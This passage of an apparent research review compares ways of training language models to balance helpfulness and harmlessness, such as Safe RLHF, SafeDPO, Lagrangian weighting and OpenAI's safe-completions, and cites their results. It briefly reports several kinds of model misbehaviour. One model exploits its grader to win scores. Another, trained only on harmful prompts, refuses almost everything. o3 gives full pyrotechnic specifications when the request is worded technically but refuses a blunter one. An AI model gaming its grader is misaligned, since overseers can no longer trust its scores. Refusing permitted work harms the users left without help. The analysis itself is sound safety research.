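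Both bounds are averages over the whole training run, so a very safe model late in training can offset an unsafe one early on. This is another form of the averaging problem, and it means the bounds don't guarantee anything about the final model. The faster algorithm also needs human comparisons for every combination of situation and action. Liu and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 40 combinations (10 situations and 4 actions), but a language model has far too many to list. Their second algorithm avoids this by making small random changes to the model and asking people whether the answers improved. It learns much more slowly. Halving the term that depends on training length takes 16 times as many updates, compared with four times for the faster algorithm.

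Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set a stricter standard, which they call SafeX-RLHF. Every version of the model that runs during training must meet the limit, including the randomly changed versions whose answers people judge. This matters if those people are real users. Their algorithm maximises

helpfulness + η · Σ log(safety margin)

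where each safety margin is the distance between the model's average harmlessness and a required minimum, and η is a small positive number. As a margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, which pushes the model away from the limit. The algorithm also uses cautious estimates of the margins and keeps each update small enough that no margin loses more than half its value. The proof needs a starting model that is already safe, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty.

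In a test on a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, 43.5% of the versions produced by the slower primal-dual algorithm broke the limit, while none of the new algorithm's versions did. The new algorithm raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, and the primal-dual algorithm reached 2.94. Safety here still refers to a model's average, so a safe version could give individual answers that are harmful.

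For now, the method proves that safe training is possible in principle. The larger obstacle to using it in practice is the amount of human feedback it needs. Chen and colleagues trained only eight parameters, with simulated judges, yet their settings work out at about 520,000 judgements per update, or some 157 million over 300 updates. The larger version of BeaverTails has about a million labels and comparisons in total. Under their theory, the number of judgements required grows between 128-fold and 256-fold each time the permitted error halves.

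### A weight in place of a limit

A simpler alternative to limiting harm is to give it a fixed weight before training. MODPO, a 2023 variant of DPO, trains on a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety. Wachi and colleagues point out that it still needs separate reward and safety models. To get a different balance, a developer chooses another weight and trains again.

Safe RLHF's adjustable price did better than all seven fixed weights that Dai and colleagues tried. That sounds like a strong argument for a constraint, but in theory a constraint on the average and a fixed weight can lead to exactly the same model. The Amherst lab sets out the conditions in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026). The reward and cost scores must stay fixed, at least one possible model must be comfortably within the limit, and training must be free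 to choose any distribution over answers. There is then normally a weight λ* for which the best model under the limit gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ* · c(x, y)) / β)

where c is the cost. This is also the best model for someone who simply maximises r − λ*c.

Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers to a question. Answer A has a reward of 2 and a cost of 2. Answer B has a reward of 0 and a cost of −2. To keep the average cost at zero, the model must choose each answer half the time. A weight of 0.5 achieves this because it gives both answers a net score of 1. If the limit were −1, the model could choose A only a quarter of the time, and the weight would have to be about 0.77 (with β at 1).

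None of the seven weights that Dai and colleagues tested worked as well as the constraint, but another might have. The constraint's main advantage is that nobody has to find that weight by trial and error. The right weight also changes whenever the reward and cost models change, as they did in each of Safe RLHF's three rounds. Chittepu and colleagues find the right weight without retraining the language model. Average cost never rises as the weight increases, so a simple search on a small set of prompts is enough. The unchanged model then writes several answers to each question and returns the one with the highest net score.

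The equivalence does not hold for stricter rules. No finite weight on cost can reproduce SafeDPO's ban on unsafe answers, because every answer the starting model could give would still have some probability. A fixed weight on cost also cannot generally match RAD's CVaR version, which penalises only the worst answers.

### Judges from the same family

Many of these comparisons are partly circular, because the models that grade the results closely resemble the models that guided the training. Kim and colleagues graded Safe RLHF and SafeDPO with PKU-Alignment's first public reward and cost models, which are nearly the same as those Safe RLHF trains against. Safe RLHF scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. Safe RLHF's large lead disappeared under a later pair of PKU-Alignment models, or under GPT-4, because it had learned to score well with one particular grader.

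The averaging problem occurred in the same test. Safe RLHF had the better average harmlessness score (11.8 against 7.7), but a smaller share of its answers counted as safe (91% against 96%).

Kim and colleagues call the later PKU-Alignment models independent, which overstates their independence because the models come from the same group. MODPO's synthetic experiments also used PKU-Alignment's models for grading. In the SafeX-RLHF test, those models both simulated the human judges and scored the results. This setup is acceptable for checking whether an algorithm stays within a numerical limit, but it provides no evidence that people would find the answers safe.

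Human ratings also cast doubt on the automatic helpfulness scores. The later PKU-Alignment reward model and GPT-4 both rated SafeDPO as more helpful than the fine-tuned model it started from. Human raters, who were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, rated 86.8% of the starting model's answers helpful, compared with 49.9% of SafeDPO's. Kim and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to a different idea of helpfulness in the PKU data, and suspect that GPT-4 favors safer answers. If so, the "helpfulness" score already includes some harmlessness, and the methods that rely on it separate the two less cleanly than their equations suggest.

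## Objections to separating helpfulness from harmlessness

Most of the methods above keep two separate judgements and differ in how they combine them. A more basic objection is that BeaverTails measures the wrong kind of helpfulness. Ji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make methamphetamine. By their definition, an accurate step-by-step recipe is helpful, even though it is extremely harmful.

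A reward model trained on such rankings learns to favour the detail that makes an answer dangerous, and the limit on harm then has to suppress it. This works only as well as the cost model does. Suppose the recipe has a reward of 4, and the cost model wrongly gives it a cost of −1. A refusal that suggests something safe has a reward of 1 and a cost of −3. If the score is reward minus cost, the recipe wins by 5 to 4. If dangerous detail had not counted as helpful and the recipe's reward had been 0, the refusal would have won by 4 to 1 despite the mistake. Reinforcement learning makes such mistakes more serious because it searches for high-scoring answers and can find the ones that the cost model misjudges.

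The definition of helpfulness is also unnatural. Someone who asks for a way to hurt themselves isn't helped, in the usual sense of the word, by being given an effective one. Dai and colleagues learned from early talks with the annotation team that crowdworkers might struggle with "artificially decoupled" preferences, and wrote guides to explain the distinction.

The main reply is that nobody was supposed to use the helpfulness score alone. Developers decide later how much risk to accept, so with the same labels they could set a strict limit for a children's homework app and a looser one for a security company's internal tool.

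Ji and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the reward model's scores and the safety labels, so the model does not simply give unsafe answers higher scores. But this correlation was calculated across answers to many different questions, while the objection concerns answers to the same dangerous question, where a workable plan could still consistently outscore a refusal.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

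The main alternative is a method that OpenAI used to train GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025). OpenAI's earlier models had learned to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse, which made them brittle. When the researchers asked o3, one of those models, how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, it gave full specifications when the request was worded technically but refused a blunter request for the same information.

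Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, one grader then scores each answer's safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

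r = h × s

A response can score high on helpfulness by doing what the user asked (direct help) or by serving the user's wellbeing or underlying goals in another way (indirect help), such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. For the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 withheld the electrical specifications but pointed to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for the equipment vendor.

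Some invented scores show how the formula works:

| Answer to a dangerous question | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Full instructions score zero, however detailed they are. But a mild violation can score higher than a safe answer if it is helpful enough, as in the last row. The formula also gives zero to both a severely harmful answer and a safe but completely useless one. Safe RLHF's cost has no upper limit, so a very harmful answer can be penalized much more than a mildly harmful one.

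Yuan and colleagues place Safe RLHF among earlier attempts to balance helpfulness and harmlessness through the training objective, and describe it as treating safety as a cost with a Lagrangian constraint. They propose a combined reward that penalises violations according to their severity and gives credit for indirect help.

Safe-completions and Safe RLHF are more alike than this suggests. Safe-completions still uses two separate scores, and a drug recipe would rate highly for direct help. If the safety grader mistakenly gave the full instructions in the table 0.9, their combined score would be 0.9 and they would beat every other answer, so OpenAI's method has the same weakness as Safe RLHF when the safety score is wrong. BeaverTails also gives some credit for indirect help, since its annotators ranked a refusal with guidance as more harmless than a bare one. OpenAI's method differs mainly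 in counting such guidance as helpfulness and in combining the two scores for each answer, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm.

### What OpenAI's results show

OpenAI's best-controlled test compared two models similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model was safer when a request could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe when the request was clearly benign or clearly malicious. Among safe answers to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain follows from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point, safety advice 2 and suitable alternatives 3, so a model trained to add alternatives will score higher almost by definition.

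The human ratings are more convincing, because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy. Three to five people judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Models compared | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe-completions, otherwise matched | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

Reviewers also tended to prefer the safe-completion models when OpenAI asked them which answer better balanced helping and avoiding harm. Safe RLHF's designers avoided collecting single preferences of this kind, but OpenAI collected them alongside separate ratings.

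The new models' unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Those two models differ in much more than safety training, so the matched pair is better evidence about the method. In that pair, the method raised helpfulness on the biological prompts by about half a point without making the answers less safe.

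These comparisons support rewarding partial and indirect help, but OpenAI tested its reward only against refusal training, not against Safe RLHF's constraint.

### Do people agree more on separate rankings?

Dai and colleagues argue that separation makes the annotators' job clearer. Their crowdworkers agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons, but on only 61.65% when they gave a single preference. Annotators choosing at random between two answers would agree about half the time, so all three figures are fairly low.

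For the larger version of BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues report agreement of 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness, about the same as Safe RLHF's figure for a single preference. This weakens the case for separating the two, because it shows that separate rankings don't guarantee high agreement. It doesn't refute the Safe RLHF result, since the data differ and pairs of similar answers are harder to rank.

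The rule that safe answers rank above unsafe ones also raises the harmlessness figures somewhat, because it left annotators little to decide in many comparisons.

Dai and colleagues also checked a tenth of the annotations themselves. They approved at least 90% of those that ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, but less than 80% of those that gave a single preference. However, 90% was also the minimum for accepting a batch of separate rankings. If the first figure covers only accepted batches, the comparison exaggerates the difference.

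Even a real gain in agreement would not prove that the labels are better for training. People would agree almost perfectly on which of two answers is longer, but a chatbot trained on that judgement would just write long answers.

### Do separate rankings train better models?

Ji and colleagues also compared trained models. GPT-4 judged each one against Alpaca-7B, the starting model:

| Training method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
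|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.57% | 82.57% |
| Safe RLHF with the highest score from 14 harm classifiers as the cost | 74.00% | 64.50% |
| Safe RLHF with the average score from those classifiers as the cost | 69.43% | 59.07% |
| PPO on single preferences | 65.07% | 68.64% |
| PPO on Anthropic's preference data | 64.93% | 66.21% |

Safe RLHF beat PPO trained on single preferences by about 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness. But the two versions with classifiers also separated helpfulness from harm, and both did worse on harmlessness than that PPO baseline, so separation isn't enough without a good measure of harm.

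The later PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has both single and separate preferences for the same answers. Ji and colleagues used it to repeat the comparison on three models, which they made by fine-tuning successive generations of Meta's Llama. Each cell gives the share of wins over the starting model, first on helpfulness and then on harmlessness:

| Starting model | PKU-SafeRLHF, single preferences | PKU-SafeRLHF, separate preferences | BeaverTails, separate preferences |
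|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 81.4% / 86.1% | 87.3% / 86.5% | 76.8% / 83.7% |
| Alpaca2 | 84.3% / 88.6% | 87.4% / 94.0% | 78.7% / 63.8% |
| Alpaca3 | 82.5% / 86.8% | 87.8% / 92.5% | 74.9% / 77.1% |

Separate preferences still do better, but by much less. They lead by 3 to 6 points on helpfulness. On harmlessness, they lead by more than 5 points for the two newer models but by only 0.4 for Alpaca1, which is too small to mean much.

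The choice of dataset seems to matter more than whether preferences are separated. Single preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF beat separate preferences from BeaverTails in all six comparisons. PKU-SafeRLHF, the newer dataset, had an advantage because its answers came from the three models that the researchers then trained. Even so, a developer with a fixed budget might gain more from better data than from a second ranking.

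Neither experiment isolates the effect of separation, because the training algorithm changed along with the labels. The single-preference models were trained on one score with ordinary RLHF, while the others had a cost model, explicit safety labels and an adjustable penalty for harm, any of which could explain the difference. A fair test would keep the algorithm the same, for example by training one model on single preferences and another on a fixed weighted sum of the two scores. Dai and colleagues trained both kinds of model, but in their discussion they compare each with Safe RLHF and not with the other.

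### Evidence from other groups

Researchers outside PKU-Alignment have found a real conflict between the two goals. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's preference data. Some learned only from the helpfulness part, some only from the harmlessness part and some from both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialist for the task at hand, but the specialists were very bad at each other's tasks. On XSTest, the reward model had to score the appropriate reply above the inappropriate one:

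| Training data | Correct when the chatbot should refuse | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

The mixed model is easily the best choice for a developer who can use only one score. The results suggest that two specialist models might do better together, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not combine them or test Safe RLHF.

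They also looked for the conflict inside the models. About half of the neurons most active for one goal were also among the most active for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Disabling these shared neurons cut the mixed models' accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. The researchers then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two specialists usually pushed the model in opposite directions. On helpfulness tasks there was almost no pattern, so the evidence of a conflict inside the network comes mainly from the harmlessness tasks.

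The problem may also shrink as models grow. In the SmolLM2 family, the mixed model's accuracy on held-out data was about 6 points below the specialists' average at 135 million parameters, but 1 point below at 1.7 billion. The GPT-2 models showed no such trend, and all the models in both families are very small by current standards.

These mixed models differ slightly from models trained on BeaverTails-style single preferences. Anthropic's data pools comparisons about helpfulness with separate ones about harmlessness, so nobody had to weigh the two in one judgement. Some of the conflict could come from this pooling.

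In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues (2025) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and found poor-quality data and flaws in how it defines its concepts. They conclude that these problems can make a model's safety behaviour differ between demographic groups. Their findings do not carry over to BeaverTails, which has its own answers and labels, but they show that separating helpfulness from harmlessness is of little use if the definitions are poor.

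TARS, a method for training models to reason about safety before they answer, used a different kind of separation, which worked fairly well. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) scored answers to harmful prompts for safety and answers to harmless prompts for task completion, whereas Safe RLHF scores every answer for both.

They recommend this split over a single general preference score for all prompts. In their own comparison, though, the two options gave similar trade-offs between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions. The split mainly widened the range of trade-offs, including safer models that refused more often. This supports the claim that separate scores make the balance easier to adjust, but it is weak evidence that they produce a better model at any given balance.

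TARS also needed the harmless prompts, because a model trained only on harmful prompts with the safety score learned to refuse almost everything, and its reasoning became much shorter. But sorting prompts in advance raises the same difficulty that OpenAI had with o3. The pyrotechnics question could come from a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker, and TARS would have to treat it as harmless or harmful before seeing the answer.
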